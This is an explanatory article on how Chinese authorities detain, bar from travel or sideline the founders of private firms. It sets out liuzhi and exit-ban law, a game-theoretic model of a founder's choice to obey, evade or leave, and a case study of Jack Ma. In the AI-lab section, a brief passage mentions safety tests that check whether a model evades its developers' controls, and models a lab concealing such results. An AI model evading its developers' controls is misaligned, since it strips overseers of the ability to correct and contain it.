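# Detention and sidelining of business leaders as discipline over Chinese private firms

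## The legal powers to detain, restrict and remove a business leader

Chinese authorities discipline private companies with fines, licence conditions and orders to change a product, as most governments do. They sometimes also act against the person who runs the company. They have detained founders, barred them from leaving the country, and pressed them to give up their posts or their public role. Personal coercion is pressure by the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) on a business leader's liberty, movement, position or wealth.

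Founders make attractive targets because, in many Chinese private firms, one person holds the controlling votes, knows the officials and lenders on whom the firm depends, and sets its technical direction. At an AI lab (a company or company division that develops advanced AI models or agents), the same person may also lead the research. A firm can pay a fine and carry on, but it may struggle to replace such a person. The founder's property can also be hard to separate from the firm's. The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国民营经济促进法* (2025), in English the Private Economy Promotion Law, requires private firms to keep their property separate from their owners', and investigators to respect that distinction when they seize assets.

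Pressure on a founder may not give the state control over the firm. The state has leverage if it can change what a firm does by threatening the person who runs it. That leverage is dependable if it works repeatedly, works on orders that officials find hard to check, and does not drive its targets away. Founders may instead learn to obey outwardly while they conceal, delay, invest less or quietly move assets and staff. The legal texts are a sensible place to start because they determine who can make a threat, how long it can last and whether anyone outside can stop it.

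### Liuzhi

Liuzhi (留置, "retention in custody") is detention by the supervisory commissions, the state's anti-corruption bodies. It takes place outside the ordinary criminal process, and detainees have no access to a lawyer. The national commission works jointly with the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI). The Supervision Law of 2018 introduced liuzhi in place of *shuanggui*, which Amnesty International (2018) described as a largely informal system of discipline inside the Party.

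This law covers public officials, but it also applies to private founders suspected of bribery. Article 15 of the National People's Congress's *Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) lists civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises, managers in public schools and hospitals, and others who perform public duties. *Supervision Law (Amendment)* (Zhu and Wei, 2024) sets the old and new Chinese texts side by side, and both versions allow a commission to hold people whom it suspects of giving bribes or of committing a crime jointly with an official. A commission may therefore hold a founder whom it suspects of paying a bribe for a permit, a plot of land or a state bank loan.

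Under Article 24, the commission can detain a suspect only if it already has evidence of part of the offence and still has important questions to investigate. The case must also be major or complex, or there must be a risk that the suspect will flee, commit suicide, collude with others, tamper with evidence or obstruct the inquiry in some other way. Almost any large bribery case would count as major or complex, so the real restraint is the requirement for prior evidence, and only other supervisory commissions check whether investigators have met it. The commission's leaders decide together. A commission at city level or below needs approval from the level above, while a provincial commission only has to file its decision with the National Supervisory Commission.

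No prosecutor or judge takes part in supervisory detention. *Criticizing Supervisory Detention of China* (2021) reports that scholars widely doubt whether Article 37 of the Constitution permits an agency other than a prosecutor's office or a court to take away a citizen's freedom.

The basic limit is three months. In "special circumstances" the commission may extend it once, by up to three more. An amendment in force since 1 June 2025 added two ways to go further:

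- If the suspect could face ten years or more in prison and investigators have not finished, the National Supervisory Commission may allow another two months.
- If provincial or national investigators discover a further major crime, the national commission may let the clock start again, once only, from the day of the discovery.

Accounts of the new maximum differ. Caixin's *China Bolsters Graft Watchdog With New Powers* (2025) puts it at 14 months, eight plus six. China Policy's *dealing with errant officials*, based on the draft, puts it at 16 by counting the two-month extension twice. The enacted text supports Caixin's figure, because it restarts the detention period under the paragraph that contains only the three-plus-three rule. According to China Daily's *Revised anti-graft law stresses supervisory procedures* (2024), the official reason for the change was that investigators ran short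 of time in major or complicated cases.

The amendment also introduced three lesser measures. Under compulsory appearance, investigators may bring a suspect in for up to 12 hours, or 24 if they need to place the suspect in custody. "Custodial care" is for people who turn themselves in or confess and who seem likely to flee or harm themselves. The commission then has seven days, or ten at most, to choose between liuzhi and release. An order to remain available for investigation bars a person from leaving their home city without permission for up to 12 months. It can be a milder option for suspects who are seriously ill or care for dependants, but commissions may also impose it when liuzhi has run out and the case is still open. On paper, a person under investigation could therefore spend 14 months in custody and another year confined to their home city.

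The commission must tell the detainee's family and employer within 24 hours, unless it believes notice would put evidence or witnesses at risk. Caixin's *China Proposes New Investigative Powers for Anti-Corruption Agencies* (2024) noted that lawyers may not intervene at this stage. The final amendment did not change that. Yan Huainan, a legal expert quoted by Caixin in 2025, called for future revisions to include a right to counsel.

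Two other powers add to the pressure of custody. Investigators may freeze deposits, shares and fund holdings belonging to the suspect or to firms involved in the case. With approval from the commission at the next level up, they may also recommend leniency for a suspect who admits guilt and cooperates, or for someone who supplies important leads against others. A founder in liuzhi therefore has strong reasons to give investigators what they want. The statute offers leniency for confession, repayment and evidence, but has no provision for granting it in exchange for a business decision. The amended Article 43 also forbids investigators to use their office to interfere unlawfully in a firm's operations.

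### Police detention and residential surveillance

The police handle crimes without a link to public office, such as fraud or illegal fundraising, under the Criminal Procedure Law. The range of offences has grown, and Zou (2026), in *Why China's Private Firms Need Civil Remedies, Not Criminal Charges*, criticises Amendment XII to the Criminal Law for extending harsh penalties to misconduct inside private companies. Zou argues that civil suits and compliance work should come first.

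The lightest police measure is a summons. Under Article 119 of the 2018 text, which China Daily (2018) published in English, police may summon a suspect who does not need to be detained to a designated place in the same city or county, or question the suspect at home. Detention requires firmer grounds. The National People's Congress's older English text, *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), lists grounds including evidence found at the suspect's home, an attempt to escape and a likelihood of destroying evidence. Under the 2018 law, police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days before they must either get prosecutors' approval for a formal arrest or release the suspect. After arrest, a suspect can remain in custody far longer during investigation and trial.

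This route has outside checks that liuzhi lacks. The suspect may hire a lawyer from the first interrogation, and prosecutors decide whether the suspect is arrested. Xinhua's *China issues updated regulation on compulsory custody measures* (2023) describes another rule under which prosecutors and police reassess whether a suspect still needs to be in custody.

Residential surveillance is nominally milder. The National People's Congress's *Revising the Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018) allows courts, prosecutors and police to order it for up to six months. In the ordinary form, the suspect stays at home. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, describes conditions ranging from fairly free movement, with notice to the police, to six months of complete isolation.

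Residential surveillance at a designated location moves the suspect to a place the authorities choose. The law permits it for suspects with no fixed home in the area. It also permits it in national security and terrorism cases if surveillance at home could hamper the investigation and a higher-level authority approves. Zhou (2021), in *Residential Surveillance at a Designated Residence*, calls it a special form of pre-trial detention, although its stated purpose was to reduce custody before trial. The "no fixed home" condition can cover ordinary economic suspects, because if police from another province take a founder back to their city, the founder may well have no home there.

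### Exit bans

An exit ban stops a named person from leaving China but leaves them free inside the country. Authorities can impose one without detaining the person or bringing a criminal charge, and a founder under a ban can keep running the firm. Chinese officials imposed exit bans on the founders of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents.

Several laws provide for exit bans. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law covers criminal suspects, people whom a court has barred from leaving because of an unresolved civil case, and people whose departure a State Council department considers a possible danger to national security. With approval at provincial level or above, supervisory commissions may also ban a person under investigation "and related persons", which could include relatives and colleagues. A commission's ban has no maximum length, but the commission must lift it promptly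 when it is no longer needed.

State Council Order No. 841 added a ground that bears directly on technology companies. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced the order on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates Article 4, which covers three kinds of conduct by Chinese citizens:

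| Conduct | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Border or travel-document offences that have already led to administrative detention | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years |
| Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years from return |
| Breaches of export-control, technology import-export "or other regulations" that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce department | None stated |

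The technology ground does not list the technologies it covers. A founder must consult other rules to learn what needs a licence, and the words "or other regulations" mean that even those rules are not a fixed set. Song and Guan, lawyers who analysed the order for companies, note one limit, which is that officials may not ban someone merely because of that person's occupation or employer, since there must be a violation. But they also say that some staff, including AI researchers, warrant particular attention, and they advise firms to ask whether cloud storage, remote access or a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. If so, a founder could commit the violation without shipping anything. They also urge special care when a core team relocates or a change of control takes technology abroad.

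The technology ground is loose in two other ways. Article 4 requires no prior penalty or court finding in a technology case, unlike a ban for border offences, which requires an earlier penalty, so the department that imposes the ban may also be the one that decides a violation took place. The danger to industrial or technological security also need only be possible.

The ban also has no time limit, as *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou 2026) notes. Someone under an open-ended ban cannot wait for it to expire, as they could with a three-year ban, and officials have no fixed date by which they must justify it again. The quickest way to regain the freedom to travel may therefore be to satisfy the department that imposed the ban. This would make the ban useful in bargaining over, say, the sale of a company to a foreign buyer. Article 4 does not provide for that use, but it does little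 to prevent it.

Officials must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. They may withhold the notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation "or similar matters". A department that sees technological security as part of national security could rely on this exception, and the founder might then learn of the ban only at the airport. Human Rights in China objected that a ban for conduct abroad involves no court, charge, defence or verdict (HRIC, 2026). Article 4 provides none of these for technology cases either.

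The law firm CMS, in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, interprets the order and new rules on outbound investment as together providing an express legal basis for travel limits in technology exports. It expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about such deals, but it based this forecast on the legal text, before there was any record of the order being used.

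### The summons and the loss of control

A regulatory summons, or *yuetan* (约谈), is a meeting at which officials tell a company's leaders what they find wrong and what they expect. Various statutes provide for it. The Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, lets competition authorities call in the legal representative or head of a firm they suspect of a breach and demand a plan to correct it. The Data Security Law has a similar provision for serious data risks. The pressure on the company comes from what the regulator could do next. Because the meeting itself involves no custody or penalty, a court has little to review.

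Officials can also apply pressure even less formally. The Diplomat (2025) mentions reports that the government pushed JD.com, one of China's largest e-commerce companies, into buying goods from exporters to sell in China.

Sidelining means that a founder loses office, voting control or a public role under official pressure but is not detained. No single statute provides for it, though some laws cover parts of it. The Company Law bars people convicted of bribery and certain other economic crimes from serving as directors or senior managers for a period after their sentence, and financial regulators vet the controllers of licensed institutions. Neither rule gives officials a general power to order a founder who has broken no law to hand over votes. Such a founder has to resign or rewrite the voting arrangements "voluntarily", and the company then announces this as an ordinary corporate change,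 so there may be no decision to appeal. The founder is also poorly placed to refuse on political grounds, because Article 5 of the Private Economy Promotion Law obliges people who run private firms to support the Party's leadership.

### Protections and remedies

The same law, in force since 20 May 2025, contains the state's main promise of restraint. Article 60 requires investigators to avoid or minimise disruption to normal business, and to follow statutory powers, conditions and procedures strictly when they restrict anyone's liberty. Article 62 bars them from seizing or freezing property beyond the scope, amount or time the law allows. Article 63 forbids using criminal or administrative measures to interfere unlawfully in commercial disputes.

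Article 64 prohibits enforcement in other regions for economic gain. It targets profit-driven enforcement, in which local authorities, often from another province, detain people or seize assets to raise money, a practice known in Chinese slang as "deep-sea fishing". Chen reports in *China's new private sector law takes aim at 'profit-driven' enforcement* that lawmakers strengthened the provisions on cross-regional enforcement after the first draft.

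On custody, however, Article 60 mostly refers to other laws. It does not shorten any detention period or give people held in liuzhi access to a lawyer. Article 72 provides for compensation for losses from unlawful seizure and discipline for the officials responsible, but the measures it names concern property. Horsley (2025), in *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law*, finds little new substance in the law as a whole. She also notes that lawmakers dropped a clause from an earlier draft that would have made governments report regularly to people's congresses on their treatment of the private sector. Rui Meng, an economist in Shanghai quoted by the South China Morning Post, was more hopeful and thought entrepreneurs could use the law's clear limits in suits against local governments. Horsley cites a Chinese expert who is doubtful because firms seldom sue regulators with whom they hope to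 stay on good terms.

A founder's practical options depend on who is holding them. Article 65 of the 2025 law mentions complaints, administrative review and lawsuits against compulsory measures, but only "in accordance with law", and administrative courts do not hear challenges to criminal investigation measures or to liuzhi. A founder in police custody can work through a lawyer and petition the prosecutors. In liuzhi, requests and complaints stay within the supervisory system. The detainee or close relatives may ask the commission to change the measure, and it must answer within three days and give reasons for a refusal. If the commission breaks the rules, for example by holding someone past the limit, they can complain to the same commission, which has a month to decide, and then to the commission above it, which has two months. Since June 2025, the grounds for complaint have included unlawful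 interference with a business and violations of its operator's rights.

At a Beijing seminar covered by China Trade News (2025), Chen Weidong of Renmin University proposed a right to challenge which police force takes a case. The lawyer Cheng Xiaolu wanted such challenges to go to the authority that assigned the case, with a hearing where necessary. These proposals would matter most to founders whom police from other regions pursue for money.

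These texts don't show how often officials use the powers, or why. Sun (2025), in *2024年全国纪检监察机关处分88.9万人 包括73名省部级及以上干部*, gives an official total of 26,000 suspected bribe-givers against whom the anti-corruption authorities opened cases in 2024, but doesn't separate founders of private firms from everyone else. Motive is even harder to establish, because the same article of the Supervision Law would support detaining a founder who bribed a banker and, if officials had some evidence of bribery, a founder they wanted to frighten. A summons or a resignation under pressure may leave no legal document.

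## Why threatening a founder might or might not control the firm

The power to detain a founder changes what a company does only if the founder gives way and colleagues carry out the decision. Economists and political scientists have studied similar problems in wars, oligarchies and corrupt bureaucracies, and they disagree about how much a government can achieve through fear.

### Threats and assurances

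The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy. An army uses brute force when it takes what it wants, and coercion when it makes someone give it up by threatening pain they can still avoid. Coercion therefore works only if the victim knows what the army wants and believes that giving way will bring relief, because people who expect to suffer whatever they do have no reason to obey.

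In one of Schelling's examples, a government that jails criminals to keep them off the streets succeeds by locking up many of them, while one that uses jail as a threat succeeds by locking up few, since most people behave to stay out. If Chinese officials mainly want to influence founders, a rising number of detentions could be a sign of failure. One detention can also serve both purposes, because it removes one founder and frightens others.

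Order No. 841 is so loosely worded on technology that an AI founder may not know which dealings with foreign partners are safe. That vagueness may suit officials who want founders to be cautious in general, but it makes a threat less useful to officials who want a founder to do one particular thing.

Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a government takes to make its threats harsher and more believable also make its promise of restraint less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of such promises to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Both works come from international relations, where a threatened government can usually retaliate. A founder cannot retaliate against the party-state, and no outside body can hold it to a promise. To judge whether it will keep one,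 the founder has little evidence except what happened to other founders after they obeyed.

### Exit, voice and the strong ruler

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organisation by leaving (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to complain first. A Chinese founder who complains publicly may get into trouble. Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, largely withdrew from public view after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. If voice is dangerous, Hirschman's scheme implies that unhappy founders will leave or keep quiet.

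Officials have more reason to listen to a founder they need if that founder could leave, so an exit ban may also weaken private lobbying. Some political theorists argue that people who cannot leave have more reason to organise, but founders would have to organise against the party-state, and rulers have ways to keep business leaders divided.

*Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) models two oligarchs who can each produce or try to grab wealth from the other. Each gains more by grabbing, whatever the other does, although both would be richer if both produced. They therefore want a ruler who will stop the grabbing. A ruler whom either oligarch can remove alone is too weak to stop it. A ruler whom they can remove only by acting together protects them from each other, but needs to keep only one of them content and can take everything from the other. Neither oligarch tries to organise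 a revolt, because the other would gain more by taking a bribe from the ruler than by joining.

Guriev and Sonin assume that the strong ruler picks the victim at random, so good behaviour offers no protection and the threat lacks the assurance that Schelling thought necessary. Their example is Russia, where most oligarchs supported Vladimir Putin's first presidential bid on a law-and-order platform. Of seven bankers who had claimed to control half the economy in 1996, two later went into exile and one went to prison.

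Guriev and Sonin's model fits China only loosely. Chinese founders did not choose their rulers and could not remove them even if they all agreed. Guriev and Sonin treat a ruler that strong as a separate case, and suggest that such a ruler might protect long-term property rights if it could commit not to seize everything. They also leave out reputation and outside enforcement, and their contracts last only one period. A party-state that wants future private investment has some reason to care about its reputation. Their argument still shows why a strong ruler's promise is worth little without such a reason.

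### Founders and officials with something to hide

A government may find it easier to control people who have already broken the law. In *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, Darden (2008) compared 132 countries and studied Ukraine in detail to argue that graft can strengthen a state. Leaders let officials take money, keep track of who takes it, and treat it as informal pay for obedience. An official who disobeys can lose the income and face prosecution. Darden studied officials, but openDemocracy applied the related idea of a "blackmail state" to Ukrainian businessmen whom the authorities pressed for money, political support or testimony against opponents.

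A Chinese founder who once bribed an official for a permit would be vulnerable in a similar way. Darden's account assumes that leaders control the evidence and leave obedient people alone. If it held for Chinese business, prosecutors would pursue disobedient founders before obedient ones who had committed worse crimes. But the evidence remains after a founder obeys, and a new leader or rival investigator can use it later. As with other threats, the founder therefore cannot be sure that obedience will bring safety.

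In Darden's version the state holds the damaging information, whereas Rithmire's *Precarious Ties* (2023) describes relationships in which both sides hold some. Under "mutual endangerment", business people and officials share corrupt dealings, so the fall of one would ruin the other. The alternative is "mutual alignment", in which a regime arranges its institutions so that capitalists invest in growth. Rithmire attributes the difference to how much the two groups trusted each other when the regime took shape and how the country later liberalized its financial system. According to a summary by NCUSCR (2024), a US non-profit that works on relations with China, Rithmire finds that deep distrust in both China and Indonesia led to fraud, cronyism and the movement of assets abroad.

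Rithmire and Chen (2021), in *The Emergence of Mafia-like Business Systems in China*, found mutual endangerment in large private business groups that plunder assets, hide their structure and manipulate the financial system to grow and survive. A powerful patron could shield the founder of such a group from punishment for years. Once the patron fell, investigators might detain the founder even if the firm had been obedient, and they might want testimony more than any change in the firm's business. This account fits groups built on loans and political access. It may fit a young AI lab less well if the lab has relied on venture capital, though even that lab may need officials' help with land, power or chips.

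### A small model

Much of this fits into a simple model of one founder and one order. The founder can obey, disobey in secret or leave. Obeying costs *c*, for example in lost profit. If the founder disobeys, officials catch and punish the founder with chance *s*. Officials may also punish any founder for reasons unconnected with the order, with chance *a*. Punishment costs *L*, and the founder suffers it at most once. Leaving costs *e*. The average costs are then:

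- Obeying: *c* + *aL*, because obedience does not remove the arbitrary risk.
- Disobeying: *aL* + *s*(1 − *a*)*L*, because officials can still catch a founder whom they have not already punished for something else.
- Leaving: *e*.

A founder who stays faces the arbitrary risk *aL* whether they obey or disobey, so that term cancels out when they compare the two. The founder prefers to obey when *c* is less than *s*(1 − *a*)*L*, and leaves when *e* is less than the total expected loss from the better way of staying. Arbitrary punishment weakens the state's position in both comparisons because it reduces the extra danger of disobeying and makes staying less attractive.

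The numbers in this table are invented, with *L* = 100, *c* = 20 and *e* = 40.

| Arbitrary risk (*a*) | Chance of being caught (*s*) | Cost of obeying | Cost of disobeying | Cost of leaving | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 25 | 90.5 | 40 | Obeys |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 25 | 24 | 40 | Disobeys in secret |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 50 | 93 | 40 | Leaves |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 50 | 44 | 40 | Leaves |

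When the arbitrary risk, *a*, is 0.05, the founder obeys once the chance of being caught, *s*, passes about 0.21. When *a* is 0.3, better detection makes no difference, because obeying is worse for the founder than leaving. Rising arbitrary risk can also drive out obedient founders before disobedient ones, which is awkward for the state. An obedient founder leaves once *a* passes 0.2, while a founder with a 0.2 chance of being caught can keep disobeying until *a* reaches 0.25.

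Officials might respond with harsher punishment, which can work if arbitrary risk is low. In the table's second row, when *L* rises from 100 to 150, the founder expects to lose 27.5 by obeying and 36 by disobeying, and so obeys. An arbitrary risk of 0.3 creates Pauly's dilemma, because no level of punishment makes the founder obey an order that is hard to check. *L* would have to exceed about 143 before the founder preferred obeying to disobeying, but the founder would prefer leaving to obeying once *L* passed about 67.

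An exit ban raises *e*. Suppose it doubles the cost of leaving to 80. The two founders who would have left at *a* = 0.3 now stay. The one with a 0.9 chance of being caught obeys, at a cost of 50, and the one with a 0.2 chance disobeys, at a cost of 44. The ban keeps both in the country but secures obedience only where officials can check. It also applies only to a named person, so investors may still move money and researchers may still take jobs abroad.

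### Three orders to an AI lab

Suppose that officials order a lab to cancel its sale to a foreign company. They can see whether it obeys, because a buyer needs to take over shares, staff or technology, and money usually passes through banks, so a 0.9 chance of being caught seems reasonable. But a founder who expects to become very rich from the sale would lose much more than 20 by cancelling it. If that loss, *c*, is 60 and *a* is 0.05, the founder's expected loss is 65 from obeying, 90.5 from disobeying and 40 from leaving, so the founder leaves. If leaving would instead mean a loss of 80, the founder stays and cancels the sale. Officials therefore have a strong reason to impose the exit ban before they give the order.

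Officials can only partly check whether a lab obeys an order to report its safety tests truthfully. These tests might check whether a model helps users make weapons or evades its developers' controls. Officials can see that a report arrived and can repeat some tests, but they may not know which tests the lab left out or whether it tested the version it released. Suppose they have a 0.3 chance of catching a serious omission. If the risk of arbitrary punishment is 0.05, the founder's expected loss is 25 from reporting truthfully and 33.5 from concealing, so the founder reports truthfully.

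That conclusion changes if an honest report of an alarming result carries, say, a one-in-ten chance that officials will punish the founder for the result. The founder's expected loss from honesty is then 34.5, slightly more than from concealment. The threat that officials use to demand candour can therefore make founders afraid to be candid. Officials could reduce the problem by promising not to punish results that a lab reports promptly, but the founder would have to believe them.

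A limit on computing power is the hardest order to enforce. Labs train a model by running large numbers of chips on data for weeks or months, and a government might cap the computation used in one training run. A lab could divide the work between data centres, rent chips through another company or record part of the training as something else. Its own engineers keep most of the records. If the chance of being caught is 0.2, the founder disobeys even when the risk of arbitrary detention is low. Meters on chips, access to cloud providers' records and protected channels for staff to report breaches would help more than longer detention, unless officials could avoid imposing the longer detention on founders who obeyed.

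### Objections to the model

The state may not need the founder's cooperation. Officials can push the founder out and install someone else, which is closer to Schelling's brute force than to a threat. A successor who shares the officials' aims will lose less by obeying. Party representatives inside the firm could also make disobedience more likely to be detected. According to NCUSCR's summary, China seems to have borrowed from Malaysia in giving the party-state a role in corporate governance. These methods should work well for decisions about ownership or public statements, but less well for technical orders if the new people do not understand the research or if the engineers leave with the founder.

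Detention can also damage a firm that the state needs. If officials depend on a lab for military or industrial technology, its founder may doubt that they would carry out the threat. In the model, *s* is the chance that officials notice disobedience multiplied by the chance that they then punish it. If officials notice 90 per cent of violations but punish only one in five of those, *s* is 0.18, which is too low to secure obedience in the table's first row. Exit bans partly avoid this problem, since a founder under a ban can keep working. Officials may also accept the damage to one firm to frighten the rest.

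Perhaps the biggest omission is loyalty. A founder who wants China to lead in AI, or who thinks a sale abroad would be wrong, may give up little or nothing by obeying. Government contracts and protection from competitors could have a similar effect. Such a founder might keep to a computing limit even if nobody checks. When officials can easily monitor an order, loyalty and fear are hard to tell apart because both produce obedience. Threats may also weaken loyalty, especially if loyal founders see officials detain people like them.

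The model also treats the state as one actor, but a founder may face a ministry, a financial regulator, a city government, police from another province and an anti-corruption commission. One body's assurance may not bind the others, and obeying one agency's order to expand quickly could mean breaking another's rules. If seven bodies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of punishing an innocent founder, the combined chance would be about 30 per cent, which is enough to make the founder in the table's first row leave instead of obeying. Profit-driven enforcement could add to this risk even if leaders in Beijing oppose it.

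### What the theories predict

If threats give the state dependable leverage, we would expect founders to reverse specific decisions soon after the pressure starts, and officials to ease the pressure once they do. If restrictions continue long after a founder has given way, other founders would learn that obedience earns little. Founders would probably obey quickly on sales, voting rights and public statements, but evade more on test results and computing power. Successful evasion leaves few traces, so an absence of scandals would be weak evidence that labs obey. Audits, leaks and accounts from former employees would be better evidence.

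If founders think detention is arbitrary and anyone could be next, investment should fall even at firms with no connection to the disputed conduct, and more owners should move money or family abroad. If only firms with similar conduct react, founders probably see the detention as punishment for something they can avoid. Exit bans should reduce departures among the people they cover but could prompt founders who expect a ban later to leave sooner. A cautious founder might register a new AI company abroad from the start.

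The timing of detentions and the choice of targets can help distinguish the explanations. If detentions are ordinary law enforcement, they should follow the seriousness of the offence. On Darden's account, defiance would matter more than the size of the crime, and under mutual endangerment, detentions would often follow the fall of a patron. The model would be hard to reconcile with founders who stay and invest freely when arbitrary detentions are frequent and no exit bans keep them in the country, or with labs that accept a burdensome computing limit even though nobody can check compliance.

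## The case of Jack Ma, 2020 to 2026

Jack Ma founded Alibaba in 1999 and became the most famous entrepreneur in China. He also controlled Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate whose payment app, Alipay, had about a billion users. Ant had expanded from payments into loans, insurance and investment funds, and in the autumn of 2020 it was about to raise roughly $35 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest such sale in history. The sale collapsed days after Ma publicly criticised financial regulators. Over the next few years he gave up control of Ant and said little in public, but no authority ever announced that it had detained or charged him or barred him from travelling.

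### The speech and the halted listing

On 24 October 2020 Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a financial conference in Shanghai. He had already retired from all his corporate roles, as Wang noted in *Jack Ma urges financial regulation reform*, so officials could not punish him by taking away a post. According to the English translation on the blog Interconnected, he said he had been torn about whether to speak. He compared the Basel Accords, international standards that limit the risks banks can take, to a seniors' club, and said that China's problem was the lack of a developed financial system, not systemic risk. He said Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral, and he wanted lenders to judge borrowers by data instead, as Ant did. He also cited Xi Jinping twice to support his argument.

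The timing made the speech more provocative. Ant had set its share price the night before, and in a recorded address to the same summit, Vice-President Wang Qishan warned the industry against speculation, as Fortune (2020) reported.

On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma to a joint meeting, which Fortune (2020) called rare. Regulators published draft rules on online lending the same day. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing. In its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the exchange told Ant that it might no longer meet the conditions for a listing. The exchange cited a change in the regulatory environment and the regulators' summons of Ma, Ant's "ultimate controller", and of its executive chairman and chief executive.

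Ant and its underwriters then suspended the offering and refunded investors. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as their own decision, which the exchange respected and supported. It is less certain who gave the original order. Malay Mail (2020) carried a summary of a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed Chinese officials said Xi had personally decided to stop the sale.

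### Three months out of sight

Ma did not appear in public again until 20 January 2021, 88 days after the speech and 79 days after the meeting with regulators, when he spoke by video to a group of rural teachers. Some speculated that the authorities were holding him or that he had fled the country, but nobody has produced a document or witness to support either story.

Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported in December 2020 that the government had advised Ma to stay in China. If officials did give that advice, it worked like an informal exit ban that had lapsed by October 2021, when Ma travelled to Spain. Rumours about him continued long after he reappeared. In May 2022 state television reported that security officers in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, had taken action against a suspect surnamed Ma. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent before it became clear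 that the suspect was someone else.

### A record fine and a call to France

Antitrust officials raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021 they fined it 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic sales, according to China Justice Observer. Alibaba had forced merchants to choose between its platform and its rivals'. The fine was three times the previous Chinese record, and Caixin Global (2021) quoted the company as accepting it "with sincerity". On 12 April financial regulators ordered Ant to correct unfair competition in its payments business, and on 13 April officials called in 34 large internet companies, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

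In the same month, Ma telephoned a friend in France on behalf of the Chinese authorities. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained a transcript from French court records and published its account in 2025. It calls the friend H., a Chinese-born businessman with Singaporean citizenship. French police had arrested H. on an Interpol notice requested by China over alleged money laundering, but Chinese anti-corruption investigators wanted him to testify against Sun Lijun, a former vice-minister of public security.

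Ma told H. that officials had said only Ma could persuade him to return. "If you don't come back, they'll definitely destroy you," he warned. Two other friends and three security officials called with the same message. One investigator promised that H. would not be prosecuted and could travel freely and use his bank accounts again. H., who said that the authorities had arrested his sister to threaten him, told Ma that he no longer believed anyone. He stayed in France, and in July 2021 a Bordeaux court refused to extradite him.

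This call is the clearest evidence that officials used Ma for a purpose unrelated to Alibaba or Ant. Ma did not respond to ICIJ's questions, and the published parts of the conversation do not show whether anyone had threatened him. He may have been afraid, hoped to earn goodwill, or thought that returning was his friend's best option. The call did not get officials the witness they wanted. This fits Pauly's assurance dilemma, because officials willing to arrest the friend's sister could not easily convince him that they would keep a promise.

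### Ma gives up control of Ant

Ma controlled Ant through an unusual voting arrangement, although he owned only about a tenth of the company. Two partnerships held more than half of the shares, and one firm managed both. An agreement among that firm's owners gave Ma control over how the partnerships voted. On 7 January 2023 Ant announced that the owners would end the agreement. Alibaba's filing to the Hong Kong exchange, *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure*, explains that a separate firm, owned equally by five people, would manage each partnership. Ma became one of the ten owners. His share of the votes fell from 53.46 per cent to 6.208 per cent, according to China Banking News, while the economic interests of all shareholders stayed the same.

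Reports differ on whether regulators demanded that Ma give up control of Ant. China Banking News says regulators tried to force him out. Euronews' *Billionaire Jack Ma plans to cede control of China's Ant Group* (2022) carried the Wall Street Journal's account that regulators had not asked for the change but gave it their blessing. The difference between these accounts may be small, because Ant was seeking a licence as a financial holding company, and regulators who could refuse it may not have needed to put a demand in writing.

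The change of control also delayed any listing by Ant. Chen (2023), in *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group*, explains that a company with a new controller must wait three years before it can list on the main Chinese markets, two years for Shanghai's technology board and one year for Hong Kong. All three periods had ended by January 2026. As of August 2026, Ant itself had not listed, although its overseas arm, Ant International, was preparing for a possible share sale in Hong Kong.

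### The return

Ma spent much of 2022 in Japan and returned to mainland China in March 2023. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the new premier, Li Qiang, had been encouraging him to return since late 2022, hoping to reassure private business. Officials had apparently concluded that Ma's silence and absence from China were hurting business confidence.

Regulators penalized Ant again in July 2023, fining it 7.12 billion yuan. *Ant Group's Quiet Return* (Shi, 2026) treats this fine and a smaller one for Tencent, Alibaba's main rival, as the end of the crackdown on technology companies. That year Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, down from an estimated $280 billion before the cancelled listing.

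Ma then gradually returned to public view. In December 2024 he spoke about AI at Ant's twentieth anniversary, an appearance Fortune (2024) described as rare. On 17 February 2025 Xi met private business leaders in Beijing, and state television showed him shaking Ma's hand. Ma sat in the front row but was not among the entrepreneurs who gave speeches.

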